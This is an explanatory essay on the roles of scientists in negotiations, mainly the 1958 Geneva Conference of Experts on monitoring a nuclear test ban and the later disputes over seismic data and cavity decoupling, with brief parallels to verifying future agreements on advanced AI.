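# Technical experts in negotiations over advanced AI: what they contribute and what they risk

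## What technical experts do in a negotiation

Technical experts are the scientists and engineers whom governments bring into a negotiation because they understand what the parties want to limit or know how to check whether the other side is complying. Physicists took on this work in earnest in 1958, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks on ending nuclear tests and the diplomats could not settle the terms of a ban without learning what distant instruments could detect. Negotiators would face the same difficulty with advanced AI. A treaty between states, or a pact among AI companies, might cap the computation used to train a model or require certain tests before release, and few diplomats could judge alone whether anyone could verify compliance, so they would need experts who can.

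The American and Chinese presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The two governments also plan a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but neither had said publicly who would staff it two days before the summit, according to EconoTimes's *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

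Most of the evidence on what experts contribute comes from arms control. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) defines arms control as any agreement among states to control how they research, build, field or use a weapon, which includes bans, caps on numbers and rules about conduct in war. It also finds that whether an agreement is legally binding matters little. States mostly comply because they fear that a rival will respond to a violation in kind. That fear deters them only if violations are detected, and detecting them is usually a technical job.

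### Who can commit whom

An expert at the talks is rarely a principal, meaning a person or body with authority to commit a party. A state's principal is a president or cabinet, and a company's is a chief executive or board. Diplomats work from the principal's instructions, and experts usually work for the diplomats.

How much anyone can promise also depends on the setting. Official talks, which practitioners call Track 1, are meetings of government delegations and can lead to commitments. Unofficial talks bring together people who hold no office (Track 2), or such people plus officials who attend in a personal capacity (Track 1.5). A large part of the appeal of unofficial talks is that no participant can bind a government, so a retired general or a company researcher can suggest an idea and hear the other side's objections without conceding anything.

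A back channel is private communication between leaders or their envoys that bypasses the formal delegations. It can look like an unofficial meeting, with few people and no minutes, but the participants speak for their leaders and can close a deal. Technical experts usually sit with the formal delegations, so a back channel tends to leave them out.

### Six roles

Technical experts can do at least six different jobs in a negotiation, and the nuclear test-ban talks had people in nearly all of them. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) reconstructs those talks from the negotiating records and interviews with most of the American scientists who took part.

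An adviser at home helps a negotiating party decide what to seek. Early in 1958, the physicist Hans Bethe led a panel that assessed the idea of a nuclear test ban, and the first American policies rested on its work. A government can have many eminent scientists and still lack a specialty it needs. Bethe's panel had no seismologist, although the hardest problem in the talks turned out to be telling underground explosions from earthquakes.

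A technical adviser on a delegation travels with the diplomats and tells them what a proposed clause would mean in practice. The United States kept at least one scientist on its team throughout the Geneva test-ban conference. Not every diplomat welcomed the help, and some of the scientists felt that career diplomats cared about negotiating technique and thought that understanding the substance themselves was secondary and might even hinder agreement.

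The negotiator speaks for the government and agrees to text. At the Conference of Experts in Geneva in the summer of 1958, scientists from East and West did this themselves. The Americans had what Jacobson and Stein call "very skimpy instructions", and the political scientist Robert Gilpin later blamed their errors on this lack of political guidance. By recommending one particular monitoring system, the American scientists in effect decided for their government how small an explosion it could accept missing.

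Some technical experts act as unofficial go-betweens, meeting counterparts from the other side without representing anyone. Audra Wolfe, a historian of Cold War science, told the radio program The World in late 2016 that many of the scientists who advised the American government in the 1960s were also meeting foreign colleagues as private citizens. Such ties are easy to damage. In late 1959 governments sent scientists into a formal working group to resolve the deepest disputes in the test-ban talks. Jacobson and Stein consider this an impossible assignment, and the group's failure put at risk the personal relationships the scientists had built across borders.

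Some technical experts build or operate monitoring instruments. Engineers in the Pentagon's Vela program worked on ways to detect nuclear explosions, and the first satellites for spotting tests in space went into orbit in the fall of 1963. Builders know things about these instruments that other experts only estimate. Several times in the test-ban talks, American scientists agreed to devices that nobody had yet built. The monitoring station that the Conference of Experts recommended in 1958 had no working prototype until October 1960.

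The public witness speaks to legislators, newspapers and voters. Edward Teller, who wanted nuclear testing to continue, and Linus Pauling, who wanted it stopped because of radioactive fallout, both did this. Jacobson and Stein fault both men for straying far beyond their science. They think better of Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who took care to separate the scientific part of a statement from the rest.

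Jacobson and Stein worry more about the quiet adviser than about Teller or Pauling. Anyone could see that Teller had opinions. But a scientist who answers an official's question about detection can choose from a range of honest answers, and personal hopes can push the answer toward one end of that range without making it false. A numerical answer will still look exact. Jacobson and Stein suspect that something like this happened in 1958 among the scientists who advised President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles, and who hoped for a more orderly world. They recommend that leaders hear from several scientists who disagree, ideally in the same room.

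### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring is collecting evidence of what another party is doing, and verification is judging from that evidence whether the party is keeping an agreement. A seismologist who records a tremor is monitoring. An official who decides that the tremor was a bomb, and that the other side has therefore broken the treaty, is verifying, and that judgment depends on much more than seismology.

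Negotiators use "threshold" to mean the size above which a rule applies, such as a given explosive yield or a given amount of computation in an AI training run. They also use it to mean the size above which a monitoring system can detect an event. If the rule's threshold is lower than the detection threshold, nobody can check whether the parties are obeying the rule between those two sizes.

Even above the detection threshold, analysts can miss a violation or raise a false alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 1,000 detectable earthquakes in a year and carries out one secret underground nuclear test. Analysts can show that 95 percent of the earthquakes are natural, and they never mistake the test for an earthquake. That leaves 51 suspicious events, 50 of them harmless. The treaty allows ten on-site inspections, which are visits by foreign or international inspectors to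 suspected violation sites. If the inspectors have no other evidence, the chance that one of their ten visits reaches the test site is 10 in 51, or about one in five.

That might deter a cheater. Analysts could shorten the list by clearing events more readily, but they might then clear the bomb too. Better instruments would shorten the list without that risk, and more inspections would cover more of it. Jacobson and Stein point out that a treaty can trade these measures against one another, so that extra monitoring stations make up for fewer inspections or less trustworthy station staff.

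Smaller explosions are much harder to tell from earthquakes, because earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each whole step down the magnitude scale. According to Jacobson and Stein, the usual margin of error for magnitude measurements in the range that mattered to the test-ban talks was 0.4 either way. An error of 0.4 changes the number of earthquakes analysts have to sort through by a factor of about two and a half (10 to the power 0.4). So a correction of a few tenths, which would sound trivial to most politicians, could change what a treaty needed.

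A state that opens a site to foreign inspectors to prove its innocence may also show them weaknesses that they could exploit in an arms race or a war. Lamberth and Scharre take this trade-off from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. An AI company that let a rival's engineers into its data center would have the same worry. The main American-Soviet strategic arms agreements of the 1970s left each side to rely on its own intelligence services, while the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty provide for inspections. No arrangement removes every doubt, so each government has to make a political judgment about how much doubt to accept, whatever figures the experts give it.

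### Do experts create agreement?

One school of political science holds that experts do much to make agreement possible. Peter Haas (1992), introducing a special issue of *International Organization*, described an "epistemic community" as a network of professionals with recognized expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members can come from different disciplines, but they share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project, which they presumably pursue because they think it will make people better off.

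The argument is that leaders who face an unfamiliar technical problem may not know their own country's interest in it. They ask specialists how the technology works and what a given action would probably lead to, and use the answers to work out what they want. If leaders in several countries take advice from the same network of specialists, they will tend to want compatible things. Some of the specialists then take posts in ministries and international bodies, where their way of seeing the problem becomes routine, so cooperation can outlast the distribution of power that first supported it.

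Nuclear strategy fits the theory unusually well because leaders had no experience of nuclear war to learn from. Adler (1992) argues in *The emergence of cooperation* that specialists' theories and models therefore shaped what leaders expected of such a war. In his account, an American community of these specialists did much to create the idea of nuclear arms control, which then spread to other countries. Leaders considering limits on AI systems that nobody has built yet are in a similar position. Matthijs Maas, writing about military AI, concludes from the nuclear case that organized communities of experts can help bring about arms control.

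A skeptic could argue that governments pick the experts who suit them and ask for advice when it is convenient, and the test-ban talks are good evidence for this. The United States proposed the Conference of Experts partly to quiet public pressure against testing, so that it could go ahead with its own test series that summer. It also wanted to find out whether the Soviet Union would accept controls, and it needed a diplomatic move. Later expert meetings won support because another technical conference was acceptable both to officials who wanted to abandon the negotiations and to those who wanted to continue them.

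The same thing happened in Congress. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy got its information mainly from the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed the weapons, while the Senate Foreign Relations Committee relied on the State Department and later on the government's new arms control agency. The two committees' positions came to differ much as the agencies' did.

Haas concedes a fair amount of this. Power, both within and between states, still limits what experts can achieve, and one contributor to the special issue, G. John Ikenberry, found that the economists who planned the postwar settlement could agree only on matters outside political dispute. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a study of American and Russian nuclear cooperation in the 1990s, credits a network of scientists and strategists with helping to support the joint programs. Many of those programs later faltered, which analysts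 often attribute to high-level politics. The research also hasn't settled how often experts matter. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross 2013) found that most studies had covered only groups of scientists and single cases, which is a poor way to learn about the times when experts spoke up without effect.

Still, the skeptic has trouble explaining what followed the 1958 conference. The administration was deeply divided over a test ban, and its scientists all but committed it to negotiate by agreeing on a control system. Jacobson and Stein think that without some such push the United States might never have entered the negotiations at all. Governments choose whom to ask, but they have much less control over the consequences of the answer. The best cases for testing the two theories against each other are probably those in which experts brought back something their own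 side did not want.

### Three questions for every case

The experts' claim to a place in the negotiation rests on what they could verify. An assessment of that should count only the instruments that exist, leaving out those that engineers expect to build.

An expert can be right and persuade nobody. Some listeners believe an expert because they have seen the data or respect the expert's work. Others do so because the expert is on their side, which doesn't help persuade the other delegation. The listener's own knowledge also matters. Eisenhower and Dulles were educated before the First World War and knew little modern science. John F. Kennedy, according to his science adviser Jerome Wiesner, "made himself an expert on these subjects", and Jacobson and Stein believe he could not have coped with the expert advice he received otherwise.

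Candor is a readiness to state uncertainties, weaknesses and unwelcome findings to one's own side or the other, and it can mean accepting findings that hurt an agreement the expert favors. Bethe strongly favored a test ban, but when another American physicist, Albert Latter, worked out how a cheater might muffle an underground explosion, Bethe readily agreed that the theory was correct. Jacobson and Stein judged that nothing did more than this theory to dampen American enthusiasm for the ban.

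## The 1958 Geneva Conference of Experts

Scientists from eight countries met in Geneva from July 1 to August 21, 1958, to work out whether anyone could monitor a ban on nuclear tests. The United States, Britain, France and Canada sent a single Western delegation, and the Soviet Union came with Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. Scientists had often advised diplomats, but Jacobson and Stein consider this the first time that governments gave a group of scientists a negotiating task of its own.

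### Why Washington proposed it

Nuclear fallout had worried the public since March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll spread fallout over some 7,000 square miles and contaminated a Japanese fishing boat. By January 1958 more than nine thousand scientists had signed Linus Pauling's petition to stop testing. The Soviet Union then finished a rapid series of tests and, on March 31, announced that it would stop testing. The United States was about to begin a large series of its own, and Secretary of State Dulles admitted that Moscow had scored a propaganda victory.

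The administration wanted a reply that would let it go ahead with the summer tests. Western diplomats had been suggesting technical talks on monitoring since 1957 and the Soviet government had never accepted, so the idea seemed safe to repeat. Dulles apparently drafted a letter proposing such talks himself in early April. When somebody asked what would happen if the Soviets said yes, he answered that this was extremely unlikely. He seems to have thought that if they did, they would have to either accept real inspection or refuse it in public, and the United States would look good either way.

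Eisenhower repeated the offer on April 28, in a letter that the State Department wrote without consulting the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission. He now called technical studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect." That wording would make it awkward to decline to negotiate after successful technical talks, but nobody in the government had planned for them to succeed. Soviet Premier Nikita Khrushchev accepted on May 9, which surprised most American officials.

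The Soviet government held that a common finding by the experts would oblige everyone to stop testing. The American government disagreed, and the two never resolved the question.

### The delegations and their instructions

The three Americans on the Western panel were Ernest Lawrence, who directed the University of California's Radiation Laboratory, the physicist Robert Bacher, and James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories. In *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the historian Kai-Henrik Barth (1998) describes Lawrence as an opponent of a test ban, Bacher as a moderate supporter and Fisk as a "neutral" chairman. Lewis Strauss, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission, had first wanted Edward Teller, but settled for Lawrence after other officials objected strongly. Lawrence fell seriously ill during the conference, which may have upset the panel's balance, though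 other scientists from his laboratory kept in touch with Teller by cable and telephone.

Jacobson and Stein take the balancing of the panel by opinion as a sign that officials knew the scientists would have to exercise judgment and that their personal views could affect it. There would have been little reason to balance the panel if it only had to report what instruments could do.

The same officials gave the panel very little guidance. At an early planning meeting, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Dulles said the first problem was to pick a chairman, and James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, asked whether they shouldn't settle the terms of reference first. The department later drafted terms of reference instructing the scientists to seek a common understanding of the detection techniques, assess each one and outline possible systems. The scientists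 did not learn what standing their report would have.

Dulles told reporters on June 10 that he did not expect "any need for political guidance." In the same answer he said the experts might find that a system "isn't 100 percent perfect but it is good enough," perhaps with a 75 percent chance of catching an evasion. This left the experts to decide how much was good enough, which was the main political question. The National Security Council, where the President might have answered it, had discussed the Bethe panel's findings for 45 minutes that April and spent about five of them on detection.

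Dulles did give the panel political direction on one point. Any system had to cover mainland China, because otherwise the Soviet Union might test there in secret. But the United States did not recognize the communist government in Beijing, so the scientists could not mention China and had to ask for a "worldwide" system.

The Soviet chairman was Yevgeni Fedorov, a geophysicist who had worked on the Sputnik program. His panel also included Semyon Tsarapkin, a senior diplomat who never spoke in the formal sessions, though everyone present could see that he did much to decide the Eastern position. The Western panel had no diplomat. The State Department sent three advisers, aged 28 to 43.

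### Four ways to detect a nuclear test

The experts began with the instruments. An explosion in the air sends out pressure waves, and they agreed that enough listening posts would detect a one-kiloton explosion up to an altitude of 30 kilometers or more. (A kiloton is the force of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.) Sound carries much farther underwater, as much as 10,000 kilometers. Meteors and volcanoes can produce similar waves, so sound alone would not always identify the cause.

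The Soviet scientists had used theory to calculate long ranges for detecting nuclear tests by sound. Three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 measurements of real tests and showed that practical ranges were far shorter. The Soviets accepted the Western draft with small changes. Herbert Scoville, an adviser on the Western side, took this as the first sign that the Soviets wanted an agreed report. He wrote his account, *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, for official readers, and the CIA released it in 1993.

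Radioactive debris is the best evidence of a nuclear test because only a nuclear explosion produces it in that form. Ground posts would collect it 5 to 20 days after a test. Aircraft could collect it within 2 to 5 days and determine the time and place of the test more precisely. The Soviet scientists, whose government feared spy flights, insisted that ground posts were enough and put off any conclusion for several weeks. They eventually agreed that a country could fly its own aircraft along routes set in advance, with foreign observers on board. The Western scientists sent this wording to Washington for approval, the only point on which they did so during the conference.

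A nuclear explosion above ground also gives off a burst of radio waves, which is hard to distinguish from lightning's beyond about 1,000 kilometers. Scoville thought the Soviets had their strongest technical position on this signal. One American argued that a cheater could suppress it by shielding the bomb, but then had to admit, to the Soviets' delight, that the bomb in his example was under 75 feet of earth. The Soviets never fully accepted that shielding would work, even after the Americans produced data from a shielded explosion on a tower.

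None of these methods works for a bomb deep underground, which leaves only seismic waves. An underground explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the first movement at every seismic station is a push. In an earthquake, the first movement is usually a push at some stations and a pull at others. One clear pull therefore rules out a bomb, but pushes at every station do not prove one, since the stations may all lie on the pushing side of an earthquake. To prove a violation, somebody would have to go to the site and find radioactive material.

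### The only underground test

All the experts' practical knowledge of underground nuclear explosions came from one test, Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton bomb that the United States fired deep under Nevada on September 19, 1957. The test was designed to find out whether the weapons laboratories could test without fallout, not to study detection, and engineers had put few instruments around it. Because the government announced the shot beforehand, seismologists at a number of stations listened for it on their own initiative, without federal money.

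Stations within about 650 miles detected the explosion. Only two stations farther away did, the more distant one in Fairbanks, Alaska, some 2,350 miles away. The trace there is so faint that an operator might have missed it without knowing when to look. Investigators needed more than two months to reach any radioactive debris, even though they knew exactly where the bomb had gone off.

Specialists disagreed about whether instruments could detect underground tests. When a Senate subcommittee asked 35 seismologists, geophysicists and geologists in 1958, their answers ranged from a plain yes to a refusal to generalize from so little evidence. The Bethe panel had been fairly confident, telling the National Security Council that scientists could design a practical system to detect and identify Soviet and Chinese explosions, except for some small underground ones.

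The delegates knew they had little evidence. According to a second State Department memorandum, Lawrence told Strauss before the conference that they "strongly felt the need for some under-ground shots," and Strauss thought he could speed up the preparations. But the next useful underground tests came in October, two months after the experts signed their report, and the results soon suggested that the Rainier estimates were too optimistic.

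In Geneva the two sides argued over how to extrapolate from Rainier. Fedorov wanted to add theory and data from TNT explosions, which made detection look easier, and the compromise was considerably more optimistic than the Americans' first presentation. Jacobson and Stein note that it was still consistent with the Rainier data. But Rainier was a single data point, so a wide range of conclusions would have been consistent with it.

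Secrecy made matters worse, because neither government let its scientists describe its detection network. Fedorov tried to show how good the Soviet network was by announcing that it had detected 32 American explosions in the Pacific that summer, and he gave the time of each. Washington had acknowledged only 14. The Americans had planned 32 shots, but two had failed, so his list hadn't come from seismographs or microphones. The Western scientists could only guess at the Soviets' method, which may have been to listen to American radio traffic from ships.

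The experts paid little attention to deliberate concealment. Bethe gave a paper meant to prove that nobody could muffle an underground explosion, but he later accepted that it was possible when Albert Latter worked out how. The Americans had no test data on explosions above 30 to 50 kilometers, and the experts recommended no method for detecting them.

### From 650 posts to 170

The experts then had to combine the methods into a network, whose size depended on the smallest underground explosion it was meant to identify. Fedorov first proposed 100 to 110 control posts but never said what they could do. The Western scientists estimated that such a network would identify 5 percent of one-kiloton underground explosions, 50 percent of five-kiloton explosions and 90 percent of twenty-kiloton explosions.

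Two young American physicists, Harold Brown and Richard Latter, calculated that a stricter standard would require about 650 posts. That standard called for identifying 90 percent of underground explosions as small as one kiloton, with a clear reading of the first movement at five stations. The Americans insisted that this was not a proposal, and Fedorov made clear that his government would not have accepted it as one.

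He suggested making up the difference with existing seismic stations. The Western side refused, because a country's own staff could disguise a bomb as an earthquake by switching a few wires on the seismograph, so that a push showed up as a pull.

On August 5 William Penney, a British physicist, presented a compromise for the West. It raised the threshold for reliably identifying underground explosions from one kiloton to five, which cut the network by nearly three-quarters, to about 170 posts. The agreed version had 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten on ships. They would be roughly 1,000 kilometers apart in earthquake zones and up to 3,500 kilometers apart in ocean areas with few earthquakes, and each would need about 30 specialists. Between 15 and 20 of the posts would be on Soviet soil.

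The network would probably detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton. Underground, it would correctly identify about 90 percent of the earthquakes with signals as strong as a five-kiloton explosion's, leaving between 20 and 100 suspicious events a year that could be resolved only by inspection. At one kiloton it could identify only a small share of the earthquakes, so inspectors would have to visit a random sample of the smaller events and hope that the risk of being caught deterred cheating. Below one kiloton the system could do very little, and it would probably have missed tests for the neutron bomb, a low-yield weapon that American laboratories wanted to develop.

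The experts wrote that the control organization "can send an inspection group" to a suspicious site. They did not specify whether it had to send one, how inspectors would search, or who could stop them. Readers in Washington could take the sentence as a promise to inspect every unidentified event, and readers in Moscow could disagree.

### How they settled on one system

On the day Penney presented the compromise, Fisk suggested that the report describe all three systems and the strengths and limits of each, which would have left the choice to governments. Fedorov would accept only a report with one system in it. The experts held no formal meetings for the next six days, and Fisk tried desperately to find out from Washington whether the Penney system was an acceptable risk for the United States. He never got an answer, and on August 11 the two sides agreed to recommend the system anyway.

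Scoville came home impressed that the Soviets had conceded sampling flights over their territory, control posts within it and, perhaps most important in his view, the principle of inspection. Many of the Americans had arrived suspecting that the Soviets wanted a weak system so that they could test in secret while the West stopped. Scoville reported that every Western representative he had discussed this theory with had dropped it. His main argument was that the Soviets had pressed for a system that could detect explosions as small as one kiloton, whereas a cheater would have welcomed the West's offer to design it for larger ones.

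One weakness in the argument is that the Soviets asked for one-kiloton sensitivity while proposing a network that, by the Western estimate, would identify one in twenty underground explosions of that size. Their later acceptance of 170 posts is better evidence, although accepting posts and inspections in principle still left them free to bargain over every detail.

Dulles passed on a much gloomier view of the talks that fall. Time reported that some Western experts believed the long, friendly talks had shown the Soviets how far behind they were in nuclear weapons, so the Soviets had lost interest in stopping tests. If so, the scientists' openness had hurt the chances of a ban. But this was secondhand speculation, and the Western scientists had mostly used test data that was already public.

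### The agreement and its price

The experts announced that a control system could work, but only with "certain capabilities and limitations." The next day, in his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), Eisenhower said that effective supervision of a test ban "would be technically possible," and did not mention the capabilities and limitations. He offered to negotiate a treaty "on the basis of the experts' report" and to stop American testing for a year once the talks began, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing.

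The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission opposed a test ban as a separate measure. They got the halt limited to twelve months, with any longer suspension dependent on progress toward other arms control. France also objected, because it was building its own bomb, but Washington largely ignored it. The United States and Britain stopped testing on October 31, 1958, the day the diplomatic conference opened in Geneva. The American halt rested mainly on trust, with no arrangement for inspection, and Time pointed out that the administration had ruled out such a halt a year before.

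Seven weeks of technical talks had produced a treaty negotiation and a pause in testing, which years of ordinary disarmament diplomacy had not. But the scientists had also, in effect, set the threshold for the United States. That choice belonged to the President, because it depended on how much a secret two-kiloton test would improve the Soviet arsenal and how much risk the country should run for a treaty.

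In a 1962 book on American scientists and nuclear weapons policy, Robert Gilpin criticized both the lack of guidance and the scientists themselves, who he wrote "fell into a number of regrettable errors." Other critics complained that the report was too optimistic about underground tests. Jacobson and Stein reply that the technical work was probably as good as anyone could have done with the knowledge available in 1958, and that by 1966 further experiments had removed the basis for calling it too optimistic. They prefer to judge the task rather than the people who carried it out. The government had called the meeting mostly for short-term reasons, and it succeeded by those standards, but Jacobson and Stein think it fell far short of rational decision-making as a way to choose national policy.

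Their defense is persuasive on the science. Fisk also acted well, because he saw the political question and asked the people who should have answered it. The scientists' record on politics is more mixed. When Fedorov wanted to discuss how many foreigners would staff each post and which countries would get posts first, the Western side ruled out both subjects as political, yet the scientists settled the threshold, which was at least as political. Many of them seem not to have realized until August that diplomats would negotiate from their report. They could have insisted on Fisk's three systems and risked ending without an agreed report, but after six days of silence from Washington it is hard to blame them for accepting the agreement they had.

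Because the report listed only one system, it was also hard to change. For the next three years, 170 to 180 posts was the fixed starting point for the talks. The Soviet government treated the report as settled, and as a result negotiators lost most of their room to trade off posts against inspections, and any American who wanted to adjust one part of the report seemed to be going back on a deal. That impression was partly fair, because the American government was divided over whether it wanted a ban. When American diplomats brought new seismic data to Geneva in January 1959, the Soviets could point to the report, which American scientists had signed.

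## New evidence and the dispute over inspections, 1959 to 1963

The new seismic data came from tests that the United States rushed through in Nevada before its testing halt began on October 31, 1958. Eight of the explosions were underground, but only two, Logan (5 kilotons, October 16) and Blanca (19 kilotons, two weeks later), gave seismologists enough data for a meaningful analysis. Their signals suggested that the experts who met in Geneva that summer had been too hopeful. The President's Science Advisory Committee reviewed and approved this finding, even though it was, according to Jacobson and Stein, the body in Eisenhower's administration most favorable to a test ban.

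### Correcting Rainier

Seismologists had originally put Rainier's magnitude at 4.25, using readings from seven permanent stations. They had ignored three other stations within the same distance that recorded nothing. For the Logan and Blanca explosions, the same seven stations gave readings about 0.2 higher than the average for a larger group of 17. Their readings for Rainier were probably too high as well, so the seismologists lowered its magnitude to 4.06.

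The lower figure meant that analysts would have to tell a bomb of Rainier's size apart from more earthquakes. If earthquakes are ten times as common at each whole step down in magnitude, the shift of 0.19 meant about one and a half times as many (10^0.19). The paper that Washington sent to Geneva put the increase at about double. But both magnitudes had the usual uncertainty of 0.4, so the correction was smaller than the measurement error. The scientists who first briefed American and British diplomats on the results also thought the correction was within the error, and nobody at that briefing considered the findings very important.

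A second finding, that the first push from Logan and Blanca was fainter than expected, did more damage. Analysts relied on the direction of the first movement to identify earthquakes. If background noise hides a faint push, the pull that follows looks like the first movement, and a bomb can pass for an earthquake. The Americans therefore decided to trust a first movement only if it was at least three times as strong as the noise, whereas the Geneva experts had accepted twice. Fewer earthquakes would give such a clear signal, so more of them would remain suspected bombs.

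The experts had estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year, at five kilotons and above, would go unidentified. The American paper raised that estimate at least tenfold. The estimated number of earthquakes had only doubled, so most of the increase must have come from the stricter rule about first movements. In March 1959 a panel under Lloyd Berkner, who ran a consortium of research universities, settled on 1,500. The panel thought that better equipment and methods, including 100 seismometers at each station instead of 10, could cut this to 300. Without those improvements, the network would perform at 20 kilotons roughly as well as the experts had promised it would at 5.

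### Telling the Soviets

James Wadsworth, the chief American delegate, gave the new findings to Tsarapkin, by now the chief Soviet delegate, in a short private meeting on January 5, 1959, just before the diplomatic conference resumed. Wadsworth had no proposal to go with them. Tsarapkin refused to have scientists study the findings. He said that negotiations needed a fixed basis and that somebody could always produce new data, and he accused the West of looking for an excuse to send ten times as many inspection teams. Two Soviet scientists wrote in *Pravda* that the change in Rainier's magnitude was within the margin of error and that the instruments in Nevada did not match the ones the Geneva experts had specified. Both points were correct, although no permanent station anywhere had the specified instruments yet.

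By one account Eisenhower "blew his stack" when he heard about the new data. But he decided that the government had to tell the Soviets and the American public the truth, and he came to think the Soviet reaction would be a useful test, since Soviet scientists could check the findings for themselves. Secrecy probably wouldn't have worked anyway, because many of the seismograms were public and American opponents of a ban could have leaked the results through Congress at a worse moment.

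Sending the data without a remedy is harder to defend. According to Jacobson and Stein, several State Department officials believed that the agencies would never agree on a reasonable remedy. But Killian had appointed Berkner's panel a week earlier to look for ways to restore the network's abilities, and neither the paper for Geneva nor the public statement mentioned the panel. Mentioning it would have had little downside and might have made the bad news look less like a pretext.

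Wadsworth later wrote that the data "spread a pall over the negotiations from which they never completely recovered." Opponents of a ban treated the data as proof that they had been right. Some members of the science committee came to feel they had approved the new figures too hastily. Wolfgang Panofsky told Congress in 1960 that seismologists knew the frequency of small earthquakes only for California and New Zealand. He said the uncertainty in applying those figures to the Soviet Union was considerably larger than the change the new data had made, and that Americans had probably overemphasized the issue. Bethe told senators in February 1959 that scientists badly needed more information, but the testing halt kept them from getting it through new nuclear explosions.

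### Muffling an explosion

Edward Teller, who now ran the weapons laboratory that Lawrence had directed, wanted to show the science committee that a cheater could hide a test from the Geneva network. He asked scientists at the laboratory and at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its work for the Air Force, to think of ways to do it. They came up with several, including a porous container like an eggshell and an expanding one like a lung, but none looked very practical. Then Albert Latter of RAND went back to an idea that Bethe had dismissed in Geneva, setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity.

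A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes the rock around it, and the outward push sends out strong seismic waves. In a large cavity, the pressure has spread out by the time it reaches the wall. If the cavity is big enough for the bomb, the rock flexes and springs back without breaking, and much less of the energy leaves as seismic waves. Specialists call this decoupling. Latter found that Bethe's calculations did not apply to a cavity this large, though he found no mistake in them.

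Latter presented the theory to the science committee in January 1959, and its members, including Bethe, immediately accepted it in general terms. Latter, who had thought of the method, later told Berkner's panel that a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of 300. Bethe estimated a factor of 700, which would make cheating easier to hide, even though he was a leading supporter of the ban.

By Latter's figure, the signal from a ten-kiloton bomb would look like that of an ordinary explosion of about 33 tons, far below anything the Geneva network could identify. The cheater would have to dig a spherical hole 360 feet across and 3,000 feet underground, removing some 24 million cubic feet of rock without attracting attention. Many scientists doubted that anyone could do this, or afford it. But oil companies were already storing their products in large underground cavities, and the Atomic Energy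 Commission hired one of them to study whether a cheater could use the same methods.

The public heard almost nothing about the theory for most of 1959. The government kept Latter's paper secret until October, partly because officials feared that publishing it would teach the Soviets how to cheat. The published findings of Berkner's panel mentioned a reduction "by a factor of ten or more," which Jacobson and Stein call grossly misleading. Politicians who were mainly worried about cavities had to argue in public about the Nevada data instead. Supporters of a ban could not answer the argument about cavities because nobody was allowed to make it publicly.

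The government also moved faster to test whether cheating would work than whether better instruments could catch it. Engineers set off the first of a series of chemical explosions in a Louisiana salt mine in December 1959, and by the following spring the results had largely confirmed Latter's theory, while the Vela program to improve detection was barely under way. Contracting out most of Vela's work took time, and the government had also given the program to the Defense Department, which was not enthusiastic about a ban.

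### Agreement about space, disagreement underground

Scientists from the three nuclear powers met twice more in Geneva in 1959, and the two meetings went very differently. Technical Working Group I, which met from June 22 to July 10, dealt only with detecting explosions at high altitudes and in space, where the 1958 experts had recommended no method. Panofsky led the Americans. Officials tracked him down during a family drive across the country, and he spoke with the Secretary of State for 15 minutes before leaving for Geneva. As in 1958, nobody told the scientists how large an undetected explosion the United States could accept, or how much it would pay for a monitoring system.

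The scientists agreed on nine of the ten methods they considered, including detectors on satellites. Fedorov refused the tenth, a kind of radar, because it could serve "purposes having nothing to do with the control of high-altitude explosions." He meant that it could also spot missile launches. Leaving the radar out created a gap in coverage between 50 and 100 kilometers up, and a partial gap above that. The scientists' report recorded the disagreement about the radar but did not mention the gap.

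The Soviet government accepted the report within a month of its completion. The United States called it technically correct, and had earlier insisted that the lack of coverage in space stood in the way of a treaty. But it did not offer treaty language for a high-altitude system until April 1961, because its agencies could not agree on how much risk to accept and few officials wanted to pay for the system.

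Technical Working Group II met from November 25 to December 18 to discuss underground tests. Soviet diplomats had resisted such a meeting for most of the year, and the delegations spent three weeks arguing over its terms of reference. Fisk led the Americans, who included Bethe, Latter, Panofsky and Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist who had led the analysis of the Nevada data. Fedorov led the Soviets. Jacobson and Stein infer from the Soviet scientists' behavior that the scientists had orders not to accept anything that made the 1958 system look weaker or implied more posts and inspections on Soviet soil.

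Romney presented the Nevada data first. The Soviet scientists wanted to leave extreme readings and some others out of the averages, and they concluded that the data implied fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for explosions, not more. They also repeated the complaint about instruments. In the second week the two sides found that the English and Russian versions of the 1958 report described different seismographs, so each delegation could believe that the experts had recommended the kind its own country used. The Americans had a seismograph built to the Russian text and set it up in Oklahoma beside one of their own. A small earthquake came within eight hours, and the American design recorded the first movement much better. The Soviet scientists still held that the Nevada readings should be disregarded.

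Bethe and Latter presented the cavity theory together. Bethe later said he had felt "deeply embarrassed," because the theory implied that Americans thought the Russians capable of cheating on a massive scale. He also had to tell the meeting that his 1958 calculations were wrong. He was a known supporter of the ban, which probably helped. The Soviet scientists eventually admitted that the theory was sound but pointed out that nobody had shown it would work in practice. Although this was the most damaging American claim, the two delegations came closer to agreeing on it than on any other.

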